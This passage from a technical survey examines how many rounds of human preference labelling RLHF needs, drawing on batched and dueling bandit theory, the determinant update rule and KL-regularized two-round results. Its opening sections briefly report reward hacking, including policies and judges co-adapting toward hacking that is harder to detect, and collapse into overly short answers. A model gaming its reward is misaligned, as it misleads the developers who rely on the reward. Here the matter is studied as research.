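Work on choosing which comparisons people should label has the same gap. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes an earlier method, HyPER, that predicts how well a reward model would perform with different mixtures of human and AI labels, then uses those predictions to send each comparison to people or an AI. HyPER's tests covered reward models and picking the best of several responses, but not policies trained with DPO or reinforcement learning.

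Other researchers try to update the judge without any new human labels:

- In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026), a language model looks through the policy's responses for new forms of reward hacking and writes rules that penalise them, while training continues.
- *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) proposes giving the reward model access to the policy's changing internal states, so that it can adapt as the policy does.

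These methods could keep the data from each human round useful for longer. But the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a judge that adapt to each other may settle on a form of reward hacking that is harder to detect. An automatic monitor can penalise only the faults it detects, so a developer would still need people to check for the ones it misses.

### Where checkable answers replace preferences

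For some tasks, developers do not need a judge of quality because a program can check whether a mathematical answer matches the reference or whether code passes its tests. Training on the results of these checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The checker does not need updating when the policy changes, so the number of human rounds does not matter for these prompts.

Lambert's account of published recipes shows a shift from preference data towards problems with checkable answers. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million preference pairs, mostly labelled by AI, and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1, from 2025, made large-scale training on checkable reasoning problems its central stage, but still used preference reward models for general requests in its final stage.

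Checkable rewards can also fail. In some of Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, the policy collapsed into extremely short responses when the team did not update the reference policy. Shorter responses had been more likely to be correct early in training, and the policy went on to shorten its responses too much.

The two kinds of reward also train different skills. Online training on chat prompts alone cut the model's Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. A model trained on both chat and math prompts scored 57.3 on Math500. It also scored 57.1 on Arena-Hard, compared with 50.4 for the model trained on chat alone. But the combined run used 50,000 chat prompts instead of 1,000, so the math prompts may not explain the higher Arena-Hard score.

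Some tasks fall between these two cases because they have no single correct answer but do have parts that can be checked. Developers write a rubric, a list of criteria for each prompt, and an AI judge decides whether a response meets them. Lambert reports that training on rubrics has improved scientific reasoning and factual accuracy. Rubrics use specific questions, on which AI judges agree with people more often, but a policy can still overoptimise against the list, as *Rubric Dropout* describes.

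Preference labels remain important for tone, creative writing and open-ended advice, where people disagree and no program can decide which response is better. Lambert advises newcomers to start with AI feedback, but expects larger projects to add human labels eventually. He says companies regard their human data as a major technical advantage, although nobody has published a study of whether it gives them finer control over a product's behaviour.

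## How few updates does bandit theory allow?

Bandit theory is the mathematics of learning by trial and error. It shows that a learner making a million decisions in four or five batches can do nearly as well as one that updates after every decision, if conditions stay stable. If the situations it faces can change arbitrarily, the learner may need a hundred updates or more.

Bandit theory gives limits that hold for every possible learner with a given number of updates, whereas the experiments on language models could only compare the schedules that researchers tried. The limits come from studying much simpler problems, usually with numerical rewards instead of comparisons.

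### Choices, rewards and regret

A bandit problem is a repeated choice between options whose average rewards are unknown. The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", so researchers call the options arms. At each of $T$ steps, the learner picks one arm and receives a random reward from it, but doesn't see what rewards the other arms would have given. Trying an unfamiliar arm provides information but may give less reward than a familiar one.

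Regret measures this cost. If $\mu^\star$ is the average reward of the best arm and $\mu_{a_t}$ is the average reward of the arm chosen at step $t$, then

$$R_T = T\mu^\star - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mu_{a_t}\right]$$

Suppose one treatment cures 60% of patients and another cures 50%. The gap between them, $\Delta$, is 0.1. A doctor who gives 1,000 patients the worse treatment can expect 100 fewer cures than if they had all received the better one, so the regret is 100. With two arms, regret is the gap multiplied by the expected number of times the learner picks the worse arm.

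Most early work on bandits assumed that the learner could update after every reward. Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues pointed out in *Batched bandit problems* (2015) that clinical trials do not work this way. Doctors cannot wait for one patient's outcome before treating the next, so they treat patients in groups and use each group's results to plan the next group's treatment. In the bandit version, the learner fixes its policy at the start of each batch and sees the rewards only at the end. A batch corresponds to a round of preference collection.

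If there is only one batch, its results arrive after the last decision, so "no learning can happen" (Esfandiari, Karbasi and colleagues, 2019, *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits*). For the same reason, a learner with $M$ batches makes only $M-1$ updates that affect its regret.

Batches save time because many people or machines can work in parallel. *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design* (Ruan, Yang and Zhou, 2020) shows that $n$ agents who share results only between batches can finish $T$ decisions in at most about $T/n + M$ steps, where $M$ is the number of batches. With 1,000 agents and five batches, a million decisions would take about 1,005 steps.

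### Why a handful of batches is nearly enough

Even a learner that updates after every decision has unavoidable regret. The average of $n$ noisy rewards is typically off by about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so within $T$ steps a learner cannot reliably detect a gap between two arms' average rewards that is smaller than $1/\sqrt{T}$. If the gap is that size and the learner picks the wrong arm throughout, its regret is $T \times 1/\sqrt{T} = \sqrt{T}$. The best possible worst-case regret therefore grows like $\sqrt{T}$, which is 1,000 for a million decisions.

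A batched learner also loses reward while it waits for results. Perchet and colleagues studied explore-then-commit, a simple strategy for two arms. The learner pulls both arms equally often during a batch and then tests whether one is clearly better. If one is, the learner uses it from then on, and otherwise it keeps exploring in the next batch. If it still hasn't chosen by the start of the last batch, it commits to the arm with the higher average reward, because the results of further exploration would come too late to use.

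The important choice is when each batch should end. The list of end points $t_1, t_2, \ldots, t_M = T$ is called the grid. Suppose that gaps are at most 1, and ignore constants and logarithms:

- In the first batch, the learner knows nothing and can lose up to $t_1$.
- By the end of that batch, it can detect any gap larger than about $1/\sqrt{t_1}$. If it has not found a winner, it loses at most $1/\sqrt{t_1}$ per decision until the next update, for a total of about $t_2/\sqrt{t_1}$.
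- In general, batch $m$ can cost about $t_m/\sqrt{t_{m-1}}$.

A short first batch makes exploration cheap but leaves the learner ignorant during the second, while a long first batch does the opposite. The best grid makes the worst-case loss the same in every batch. If that loss is $a$, then $t_1 = a$ and $t_m = a\sqrt{t_{m-1}}$. The batches end at $a$, $a^{3/2}$, $a^{7/4}$ and so on, and the last ends at $a^{2-2^{1-M}}$. Since this last value must equal $T$, the regret is about

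$$a = T^{1/(2-2^{1-M})}$$

For a million decisions, this gives the following figures:

| Batches | Exponent of $T$ | Regret | Batches end after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 10,000 | 10,000; 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 4/7 | 2,700 | 2,700; 139,000; 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 8/15 | 1,600 | 1,600; 63,000; 398,000; 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 16/31 | 1,250 | 1,250; 44,000; 263,000; 640,000; 1,000,000 |
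| One per decision | 1/2 | 1,000 | Every decision |

The second batch removes about 99% of the avoidable regret. With two batches, the learner explores for 10,000 decisions, after which it can miss only gaps below about 0.01. Missing a gap of that size for the other 990,000 decisions adds 9,900 to the regret. The third batch cuts the regret almost fourfold, but going from five batches to a million reduces it by only another 250.

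The number of batches needed grows extremely slowly with the horizon. Compared with full adaptivity, $M$ batches multiply the regret by

$$T^{\frac{1}{2(2^M-1)}}$$

Each extra batch roughly halves the exponent. Once $2^M$ is about as large as $\log T$, the whole factor is below 2, so about $\log_2 \log T$ batches are enough. If the inner logarithm is natural, this is about 3.8 batches for a million decisions. Squaring the horizon doubles $\log T$, which adds one batch, so a trillion decisions would need about 4.8.

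These figures are growth rates, not predictions of actual regret. The proof by Perchet and colleagues multiplies $a$ by 16 and formally applies to two batches only when the horizon exceeds about 13 billion decisions. *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) later proved a similar bound, with extra logarithmic factors, for any horizon and any number of batches, and extended it from two arms to $K$. Having $K$ arms multiplies the regret by about $\sqrt{K}$, but the necessary number of batches is still about $\log\log T$.

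No learner can do much better with the same number of batches. Whatever grid the learner chooses, the gap could be $1/\sqrt{t_k}$, where $t_k$ is the end point of one of the batches. The learner has too little data by then to detect this gap reliably, so it loses about $t_{k+1}/\sqrt{t_k}$ by the end of the next batch. Choosing the grid to minimise the largest of these losses gives the same schedule and regret as before.

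Adjusting the batch sizes hardly helps either. Gao, Han and colleagues considered learners that use the results so far to choose the size of the next batch. Their lower bound for these learners is smaller by a factor of $M^2$ than the one for fixed batch sizes, so these learners might do somewhat better, but they still need about $\log\log T$ batches to reach the best worst-case rate.

### Equal batches and easy problems

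The best schedule has very unequal batches. The first of the five batches in the table contains only 0.1% of the decisions, and the fourth contains 38%. With five equal batches of 200,000, the learner would give 100,000 decisions to the worse arm before its first update. If the gap is 1, its regret from that batch would be 100,000, compared with 625 from the first batch of the unequal schedule. Perchet and colleagues show that with equal batches, the regret beyond what the problem requires can always be as high as about $T/M$. Using ten times as many equal batches would therefore reduce this excess only tenfold.

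The $\log\log T$ result concerns the worst case, in which the gap between the arms is just too small to detect. When one arm is much better, a fully adaptive learner soon identifies it, and its regret is about $\log(T\Delta^2)/\Delta$, far less than $\sqrt{T}$. For a gap of 0.5 and a million decisions, that is 25. The five-batch learner explores for 1,250 decisions whatever the gap, so its regret from the first batch alone is 312.

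To do well on easy problems too, a learner needs more batches, with sizes that grow by a constant factor. Esfandiari and colleagues set this factor to $q = T^{1/B}$, where $T$ is the number of decisions and $B$ is the number of batches. With six batches and a million decisions, $q$ is 10, so the learner pulls each arm 10 times in the first batch, 100 times in the second and 1,000 times in the third. After each batch, it drops the arms that are clearly worse than the best one.

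An arm that the learner could have ruled out after 200 pulls stays in use until the third batch ends at 1,110. The overshoot is never much more than a factor of $q$, so the regret is at most about $q$ times that of a fully adaptive learner. With 14 batches, $q$ falls to 2.7. A number of batches proportional to $\log T$ is therefore enough to keep the regret within a constant factor of a fully adaptive learner's on both easy and hard problems. Gao, Han and colleagues prove that this guarantee requires at least about $\log T/\log\log T$ batches.

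In simulations, a small number of batches also worked well. Perchet and colleagues used two arms with average rewards of 0.5 and 0.6 and ran each setting 100 times. With normally distributed rewards and between 10,000 and 40,000 decisions, their five-batch schedule had lower regret than UCB2, an established algorithm that used about 50 batches. UCB2 did better in most other settings, but it could take much longer. For a study that measured patients' infection status after six months, the researchers calculated that their schedule would take 1.5 years, while UCB2 could need 56 batches and 28 years.

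### Updating when the information has grown

A learner can also wait to update until it has gathered enough new information, instead of scheduling updates in advance. The standard rule comes from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, 2011) and applies to linear bandits, in which a list of $d$ numbers, $x$, describes each option. The option's average reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the learner has to discover the weights. Trying one option therefore provides information about similar ones.

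The learner keeps track of what it has tried with the information matrix

$$V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s x_s^\top$$

where $x_s$ describes the option chosen at step $s$, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\lambda$ is a positive constant that gives the matrix a starting value. The learner's uncertainty about an option $x$ is proportional to $\sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}$, which shrinks as it tries options that point in a similar direction.

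The determinant of $V_t$ summarises this information in one number. Suppose that $d = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, and that the learner has made 99 observations along the first axis and none along the second. The matrix then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal, so its determinant is 100. One more observation along the first axis would raise the determinant to 101, an increase of 1%, whereas two along the second axis would triple it to 300. The determinant therefore grows faster when the learner explores directions it has rarely observed.

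The algorithm stores the value of the determinant at the last update. It updates again when the current value is more than $1+C$ times the stored one, where $C$ is a constant that the designer chooses. Between updates, it keeps the same estimate of the weights and picks the option that scores highest under that estimate.

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues say only that the number of updates grows with $\log T$, but an explicit limit follows from their results in three steps.

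1. Before any observations, the determinant is $\lambda^d$. Each update requires it to grow by a factor of at least $1+C$, so after $N$ updates it is at least $\lambda^d(1+C)^N$.
2. The determinant is the product of the matrix's $d$ eigenvalues, and the trace is their sum. A product of positive numbers with a given sum is largest when they are all equal, so the determinant is at most $(\text{trace}/d)^d$. The trace starts at $\lambda d$, and each observation adds at most $L^2$, where $L$ is the greatest length of any $x$. After $T$ steps, the determinant is therefore at most $(\lambda + TL^2/d)^d$.
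3. The lower value cannot exceed the upper one. Dividing both by $\lambda^d$ and taking logarithms gives

$$N \le \frac{d\,\log\left(1+\dfrac{TL^2}{\lambda d}\right)}{\log(1+C)}$$

With $d = 10$, $T = 100{,}000$ and $L = \lambda = C = 1$, the numerator is $10 \times \log(10{,}001) = 92.1$ and the denominator is $\log 2 = 0.693$, so the limit is about 133 updates for 100,000 decisions. Doubling $T$ adds about 10 more, one for each dimension. With 100 dimensions, the limit would be almost 1,000.

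The price of waiting is a factor of $\sqrt{1+C}$ in the guaranteed regret. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that when the determinant grows by some factor, the information about any single direction grows by at most the same factor. Since the rule keeps this factor below $1+C$, and uncertainty shrinks with the square root of information, the learner's outdated uncertainty about any option is at most $\sqrt{1+C}$ times what it would be after an update. A designer can therefore exchange updates for regret by changing $C$:

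| $C$ | Most updates, with $d = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$ | Factor in the regret guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 966 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 133 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 66 | 2 |
| 9 | 40 | 3.2 |
| 99 | 20 | 10 |

With the determinant rule, cutting the number of updates from 966 to 133 raises the regret bound by only about a third. Cutting it to five would multiply the bound by about 10,000 and make the guarantee worthless, so the rule cannot match the very small numbers of updates that fixed schedules achieve.

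Most of the updates come early. If the learner explored all ten directions evenly, using options of length 1, about half of the 133 updates would fall within the first 1,000 decisions. After that, each interval would be about 7% longer than the one before. The fixed schedules also start with short batches, but their batches grow much faster.

The trigger for an update depends on which options the learner has tried, not on the rewards they produced. So even if rewards arrive late, the learner can calculate when it has gathered enough data for an update. It needs the rewards only when it makes the update.

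The rule's original purpose was to save computation. In a two-dimensional experiment, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues found that infrequent updates cut computation about 350-fold with similar regret. Limiting policy changes was not itself their goal, as *Rarely-switching linear bandits* (2019) points out, but others have since used the rule for that purpose. *Linear Bandits under Exact Sliding-Window Constraints* (2026), for example, uses it to limit how often a learner switches between actions.

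### Why one count is 4 and the other 133

For 100,000 decisions, $\log_2\log T$ is 3.5, so a fixed schedule needs about four batches, while the determinant rule may need 133 updates. The determinant rule seems to need far more updates, even though it can update at any time, because the two results make different assumptions about the situations the learner will face.

In many problems, the available options change from step to step. Each patient, for example, has a different medical history, so the same treatments have different expected results. Researchers call the descriptions of the current options the context. Contexts are random if each step's options are drawn independently from the same distribution. They are adversarial if an imaginary opponent can choose them in whatever order is worst for the learner.

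Ruan and colleagues brought together the results for both kinds of context. The table gives the number of batches or policy switches a learner needs to reach the best worst-case rate.

| Contexts | Batches on a fixed schedule | Policy switches at any time |
|---|---|---|
| Random | About $\log\log T$ | About $\log\log T$ |
| Adversarial | At least about $\sqrt{T}$, and $\sqrt{dT}$ are enough | About $d\log T$ |

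With random contexts, being free to choose when each update happens does not change the growth rate. The determinant rule's 133 updates protect against adversarial contexts, where a fixed schedule would do much worse. For 100,000 decisions in ten dimensions, $\sqrt{T}$ is 316 and $\sqrt{dT}$ is 1,000.

An example shows why fixed schedules fail against an opponent. If there are $M$ batches, at least one contains $T/M$ decisions or more. The opponent can save some feature for that batch, so the learner has to guess whether it is good or bad and gets no feedback until the batch is over. If the learner guesses wrong, it loses an amount proportional to $T/M$. To keep this loss to $\sqrt{T}$, it needs at least $\sqrt{T}$ batches.

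A learner that uses the determinant rule would escape after a few decisions, because trying the unfamiliar feature would make the determinant jump and trigger an update. This works because the learner can end a batch partway through. A learner that has to choose each batch's length when the batch begins needs about $\sqrt{T}$ batches, according to Ruan and colleagues, even if it can use all the earlier results to choose.

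Arbitrary changes in the rewards cause a similar problem. Esfandiari and colleagues consider an opponent who sets the reward of every arm at every step. Any learner with $B$ batches can have regret of about $T/B$, so it needs at least about $\sqrt{T/K}$ batches to match the regret of a learner that updates after every step. With two arms and a million steps, that is about 700 batches, compared with four or five when the rewards come from fixed distributions.

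Could a better trigger bring the adversarial number down from $d\log T$ to $\log\log T$? Ruan and colleagues prove that it could not. Any learner with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ needs at least about

$$\frac{d\log T}{\log(d\log T)}$$

switches in the worst case. For $d = 10$ and $T = 100{,}000$, this is a little over 20 if constants are ignored. The determinant rule's 133 is therefore within a modest factor of the minimum. In the proof, the opponent divides the horizon into stages and presents different contexts in each. The data from one stage say too little about the next, so a learner that skips too many updates falls behind. The usual hard examples for linear bandits would not work here. Their contexts never change, so a learner could solve them with about $\log\log T$ batches.

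The original algorithm using the determinant rule has the best known regret only when the number of options is at least exponential in $d$. To match the lower bound with fewer options, Ruan and colleagues combine the rule with a more elaborate algorithm, which raises the number of switches by a factor of about $\log d$.

### How a learner explores without feedback

When contexts are random, an early batch is representative of later ones, so the learner can explore in one batch to prepare for the next. Ruan and colleagues end batch $k$ after $T^{1-2^{-k}}$ decisions. With a million decisions, the first four batches end after 1,000, about 32,000, 178,000 and 422,000 decisions, and the fifth ends at 1,000,000.

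At each step, the learner uses the estimates from all earlier batches to rule out options that are clearly worse than another. It then has to spread its choices among the remaining options well enough to learn about every direction that might matter later. Always picking the option with the highest estimate would be risky, because the learner might try nearly the same thing thousands of times before the batch ended.

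The simplest method is to pick a survivor at random, but the upper bound on regret then grows with the square root of the number of options. If there are 1,000 options and only one of them reveals anything about some feature, the learner will rarely try it. A better method, from a branch of statistics called optimal experimental design, calculates how often to try each option to minimize the largest remaining uncertainty. A theorem from 1960 guarantees that some design keeps the variance for every option at or below $d$, in units of the noise in a single observation, however many options there are.

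Designing each step separately still leaves the regret guarantee a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ too high, because the design ignores which contexts are common. Ruan and colleagues remove this factor by using the previous batch to learn a design for the whole distribution of contexts. Their method is an elaborate version of the advance planning in Kim and colleagues' two-round proof for language models. Both methods need few updates because they plan exploration carefully, and a learner that followed its current best estimate would have no such guarantee.

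### Recent results

Since 2025, researchers have made the $\log\log T$ methods more practical and optimal in more settings. *Practical and Optimal Algorithm for Linear Contextual Bandits with Rare Parameter Updates* (Yu and Oh, 2026) lists two results from 2025. Zhang and colleagues reached near-optimal regret with random contexts and about $\log\log T$ batches, using less computation than the method of Ruan and colleagues. An earlier algorithm by Yu and Oh was optimal for both small and large numbers of options, but only if the options stayed the same throughout.

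For random contexts, the best possible regret is about $\sqrt{dT\log K}$ when there are few options and $d\sqrt{T}$ when there are more than about $e^d$, which is about 22,000 for $d = 10$. Yu and Oh's 2026 algorithms match both rates, up to logarithmic factors, with about $\log\log T$ updates on a fixed schedule.

The main idea is to separate two kinds of update that earlier batched methods treated alike. Learning from rewards may require slow retraining, so the algorithm does it only at the end of each interval. Recording which contexts have appeared and which options have been tried takes little computation, so the algorithm does that at every step. During the exploratory part of an interval, it picks the option whose reward is currently most uncertain. This keeps its choices varied without a computationally demanding experimental design.

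In simulations with 10,000 decisions, the two new algorithms had lower regret than the earlier methods, including the determinant rule, in all four settings. The faster of the two divides the decisions into eight intervals, with the first ending after 27 decisions and the second after 296. With 100 options and 30 dimensions, it ran in 1.6 seconds, compared with 2,987 seconds for the algorithm by Ruan and colleagues and 0.6 seconds for the determinant rule.

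These results narrow the gap between what theory allows and what a computer can do in reasonable time. They do not reduce the number of updates needed against an opponent, because the lower bound of about $d\log T$ rules that out. Yu and Oh replace the assumption of fully random contexts with a set of conditions on each interval, including that neighbouring intervals have the same distribution of contexts. Since this has to hold for every neighbouring pair, the distribution still cannot drift steadily over time.

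A learner that uses few batches also needs plenty of memory. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that can carry only $W$ bits of information from one step to the next. To reach the best worst-case rate with $K$ arms, this learner needs at least about $K/W$ batches, even if it can adjust their sizes. With 10,000 arms and 100 bits, that is at least about 100 batches.

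The proof uses a problem in which half the arms are good and half are worthless. To do well on this problem and slight variations of it, the learner must gather roughly $K$ bits of information about which arms are good. Nothing it observes during a batch can affect its choices until the batch ends, and at that point it can keep only $W$ bits. After $B$ batches, it can have used at most about $BW$ bits, so $B$ must be at least about $K/W$. Huang and colleagues also give an algorithm that nearly matches this limit by comparing the best arm so far with a small group of challengers at a time. The limit doesn't apply to the $\log\log T$ results, because they assume the learner can store all its past observations.

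## Do these bounds hold for human comparisons and language models?

The bandit bounds hold for human comparisons, though they require some extra labels. However, they don't give a usable number of rounds for a language model. With 4,096 features and a million comparisons, the determinant rule allows about 32,500 updates, and its guarantee is vacuous at that size. The theory closest to fine-tuning includes a KL penalty, and under its assumptions two rounds can be enough.

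### Bandits that learn from comparisons

In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options at each step and sees only which one won. *Batched Dueling Bandits* (Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan, 2022) studies learners that must choose a whole batch of comparisons before seeing any results. Option $i$ beats option $j$ with a fixed probability of $\tfrac12+\epsilon_{ij}$. The regret of a comparison is the average of the two options' gaps to the best option. If the best response beats response A 60% of the time and response B 70% of the time, their gaps are 0.1 and 0.2, so comparing A with B has a regret of $(0.1+0.2)/2 = 0.15$. Comparing the best response with itself has zero regret.

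This definition requires a best option. The weaker of the paper's two assumptions is that a Condorcet winner exists, meaning an option that no other option beats more than half the time. The stronger one ranks all the options and limits how the gaps between them combine. Suppose the best response beats the second 60% of the time, and the second beats the third 65% of the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the best to beat the third at least 65% of the time, and the stochastic triangle inequality caps that probability at 75%. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 74% and always satisfies both conditions.

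The simplest algorithm compares every pair of remaining options equally often, drops any option that has clearly lost to another, and starts a new round with more comparisons per pair. With $B$ rounds, the number of comparisons per pair grows by a factor of $T^{1/B}$ each time. For $K$ options whose smallest gap to the best is $\epsilon_{\min}$, the regret is at most about

$$\frac{K^2\,T^{1/B}\log T}{\epsilon_{\min}}$$

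If the options are ordered, a better algorithm compares them with a small random sample of options instead of with one another. This replaces $K^2$ with $KB$ but takes $2B+1$ rounds. Even with ordered options, every algorithm with $B$ rounds has regret of at least about $KT^{1/B}/(B^2\epsilon_{\min})$ on some problem.

The table shows these factors for a million comparisons. The third column gives the size of the simplest algorithm's first round for ten options (45 pairs).

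| Rounds | $T^{1/B}$ | First-round comparisons | $T^{1/B}/B^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,000 | 45,000 | 250 |
| 3 | 100 | 4,500 | 11 |
| 6 | 10 | 450 | 0.3 |

A third round cuts the main factor in the upper bound tenfold, and cutting it tenfold again takes three more rounds. The lower bound falls faster. Even a fully adaptive learner's regret includes a factor of about $\log T$, which is 14 here. So if we ignore constants, the lower bound shows that two rounds are too few at this horizon but shows little about three or more.

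### Why some targets need more rounds

With about $\log T$ rounds, or 14 for a million comparisons, the factor $T^{1/B}$ falls to 2.7 and the regret is close to that of a fully adaptive learner. As with ordinary bandits, about $\log\log T$ rounds are enough only to achieve the worst-case rate.

For example, suppose a learner narrowly fails to detect a gap of 0.1 after 100 decisions. It can wait until decision 10,000 to update and still lose only 1,000, which is the worst-case rate for a million decisions. To stay close to a fully adaptive learner, it would have to update after a few hundred decisions, and repeating this at every stage takes about $\log T$ rounds.

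Agarwal, Ghuge and Nagarajan (2022) point out in *An Asymptotically Optimal Batched Algorithm for the Dueling Bandit Problem* that this requirement is nearly unavoidable, because no algorithm with far fewer than $\log T/\log\log T$ rounds can keep its regret to $K/\epsilon_{\min}$ times a power of $\log T$. For $T$ of one million comparisons, that threshold is about five rounds, ignoring constants.

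The follow-up also improves the result for problems with only a Condorcet winner. In each round, its algorithm picks as the candidate the option that has clearly beaten the most others. It compares the options that the candidate has beaten only with the candidate, and it compares the other options with all the remaining ones. The Condorcet winner soon becomes the candidate and remains so. With about $\log T$ rounds, the part of the regret that grows with $T$ is proportional to $K$ instead of $K^2$. On several real datasets, the algorithm did almost as well as learners that updated after every comparison.

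These results suit a search engine choosing among a few dozen ranking formulas. A language model can write so many responses to each prompt that an algorithm treating each one as a separate option would never compare most of them. Theory for language models therefore has to let a comparison of two responses provide information about others.

### Comparisons and reward models

Researchers usually describe each response by $d$ features and assume its reward is a weighted sum of them. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines this assumption with the Bradley–Terry model and the determinant rule. Each comparison enters the information matrix as the difference between the two responses' features. The learner gathers pairs without labels until the determinant has grown by a factor of $1+C$. It then picks the most informative pairs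 and sends them all to people at once.

The limit on the number of batches has the same form as for numerical rewards. Learning from comparisons instead makes the regret larger, by a factor of $\sqrt{\kappa}$, where

$$\kappa = 2 + e^{z} + e^{-z}$$

and $z$ is the largest possible difference between two scores. If $z$ is 3, $\kappa$ is 22, and if $z$ is 10, it is about 22,000. The factor is large because a comparison with a near-certain result provides little information. The number of comparisons needed for a given final quality is proportional to $\kappa$, so comparison feedback mainly raises the number of labels, not the number of rounds.

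In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, the batched algorithm did about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning with the true reward. But it trains a new policy at every step, even between batches of labels, and a developer could not do that a million times with a large language model.

Xiong and colleagues analyse a schedule closer to practice, with large batches of equal size and a KL penalty. In each round, one policy is the best guess so far, and a second policy explores by writing responses whose quality relative to the first is most uncertain. The number of rounds is about $d\log d$, and each round needs about

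$$\frac{d}{\gamma^2\varepsilon^2}$$

labels, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error and $\gamma$ depends on the range of the rewards. Halving the permitted error makes each batch four times as large but leaves the number of rounds unchanged.

With 4,096 features, the formula gives about 43,800 rounds. For an error of 0.1 and rewards of modest size ($\gamma\approx0.2$), each round would need about 10 million labels. In the paper's experiments, the offline methods learned from only about 77,000 comparisons, while a hybrid method started with 25,000 and collected up to 52,000 more during training. A reward model supplied the labels. The team reports that its methods outperformed standard offline DPO, so the theorem greatly overstates what a useful improvement requires.

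### Two rounds under a KL penalty

Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, prove that two rounds can be enough when the starting policy has good coverage. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect $m$ comparisons of the starting policy's responses and fit a reward model.
2. Compute the best policy for that reward model under the KL penalty, and collect $n$ comparisons of its responses.
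3. Fit a new reward model to all $m+n$ comparisons and compute the final policy.

The first round must be large enough to estimate the reward of every response to within about $\beta$ of its true value, where $\beta$ is the penalty constant. Under the penalty, the best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, where $r$ is the response's reward, and rescales. The proof shows that errors of this size change the probabilities by a factor of at most $e^4$, or about 55. The second policy therefore produces the responses that matter for the final policy often enough to learn about them.

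The penalty also reduces the effect of small reward errors. An error of $\Delta$ in the reward lowers the penalised objective by at most about $\Delta^2/\beta$, so with $\beta=0.1$, an error of 0.01 lowers it by at most about 0.001. Since the average squared error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, the number of labels needed grows with $1/\varepsilon$ instead of $1/\varepsilon^2$.

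The resulting batch sizes are roughly

$$m \approx \frac{D^2}{\beta^2}, \qquad n \approx \frac{1}{\beta\varepsilon}$$

The coverage coefficient $D^2$ compares the largest squared error on any response with the average squared error on the starting policy's responses. Both sizes leave out the same two factors, one for the complexity of the reward model and one that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards.

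Applying the same argument to a single round gives about $D^2/(\beta\varepsilon)$ labels. With $\beta=0.1$ and $D^2=100$, the two plans compare as follows:

| Permitted error | One round | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 10,000 + 100 |
| 0.01 | 100,000 | 10,000 + 1,000 |
| 0.001 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 + 10,000 |

The second round saves labels only if the permitted error is smaller than $\beta$. For a rougher improvement, the first round is enough. The one-round figures are also only upper bounds from this argument, so a better single-round method might need fewer labels.

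*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) cites a result that a single round can also achieve the $1/\varepsilon$ rate, provided its data cover the best policy. The paper itself argues that a learner under a KL penalty can sample from the best policy for its current estimates, without a bonus for exploring. This is plausible partly because the penalty limits how far the best policy can move. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, that policy can't make any response more than $e^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before fine-tuning.

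That limit is about 22,000 for $\beta=0.1$ and a 44-digit number for $\beta=0.01$. With a weak penalty, the best policy may depend on responses that the starting policy would never produce in practice. Xie and colleagues' counterexample, in which online DPO fails for an exponentially long time, also relies on a weak penalty.

Zhao and colleagues' result is more practical than Kim and colleagues' two-round proof because both batches come from ordinary policies rather than a specially designed distribution. But it depends on the starting policy's coverage, and the reward model must be able to represent the true reward. The batch sizes are also unrealistic for large models. For a linear reward model with $d$ features, $D^2$ is about $d$ at best, and the complexity factor multiplies this by roughly another $d$. With 4,096 features and $\beta=0.1$, the first round alone would need more than a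 billion labels.

### When no reward model fits

All of these reward-model results assume that one score per response can explain people's choices. A group's preferences can break this assumption even if each person is consistent. Suppose a third of labellers rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of them prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No scores can reproduce this cycle, and there is no Condorcet winner, which is an answer that a majority prefers to each of the others.

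In *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) look for a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. They prove that RLHF with a reward model and DPO can both fail to find such a policy. Their method, self-play preference optimisation, has the policy produce several responses and rewards each one according to how often it beats the others. A response's reward therefore changes as the policy changes, because the responses it is compared with change too.

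With three answers to choose from, the general bound requires about 7,000 updates to guarantee that no alternative wins more than 55% of the time. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks much faster, in proportion to $1/T$ instead of $1/\sqrt{T}$. Cyclic preferences may therefore require many more updates than a single reward would.

Those updates do not each require a new round of human labelling. A developer could train a model on one set of human comparisons to predict which of two responses people would prefer, then use its predictions for every update. Swamy and colleagues describe this option but did not test it. Their experiments covered simple choice problems and simulated movement tasks, and a program supplied the preferences on demand. In the movement tasks, freezing the conventional method's reward model partway through training consistently made the results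 worse. This fits the evidence from language models that old labels become less useful as training continues.

### The determinant rule at the size of a language model

*Provably Efficient RLHF Pipeline* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way to apply linear theory to a language model. Without its last layer, the model turns each response into a list of numbers, which serve as the features. Only the last layer's weights then need to be learned. A model with 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 such features.

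For a million comparisons, with $C=\lambda=1$ and feature differences no longer than 1, the determinant rule's limit is

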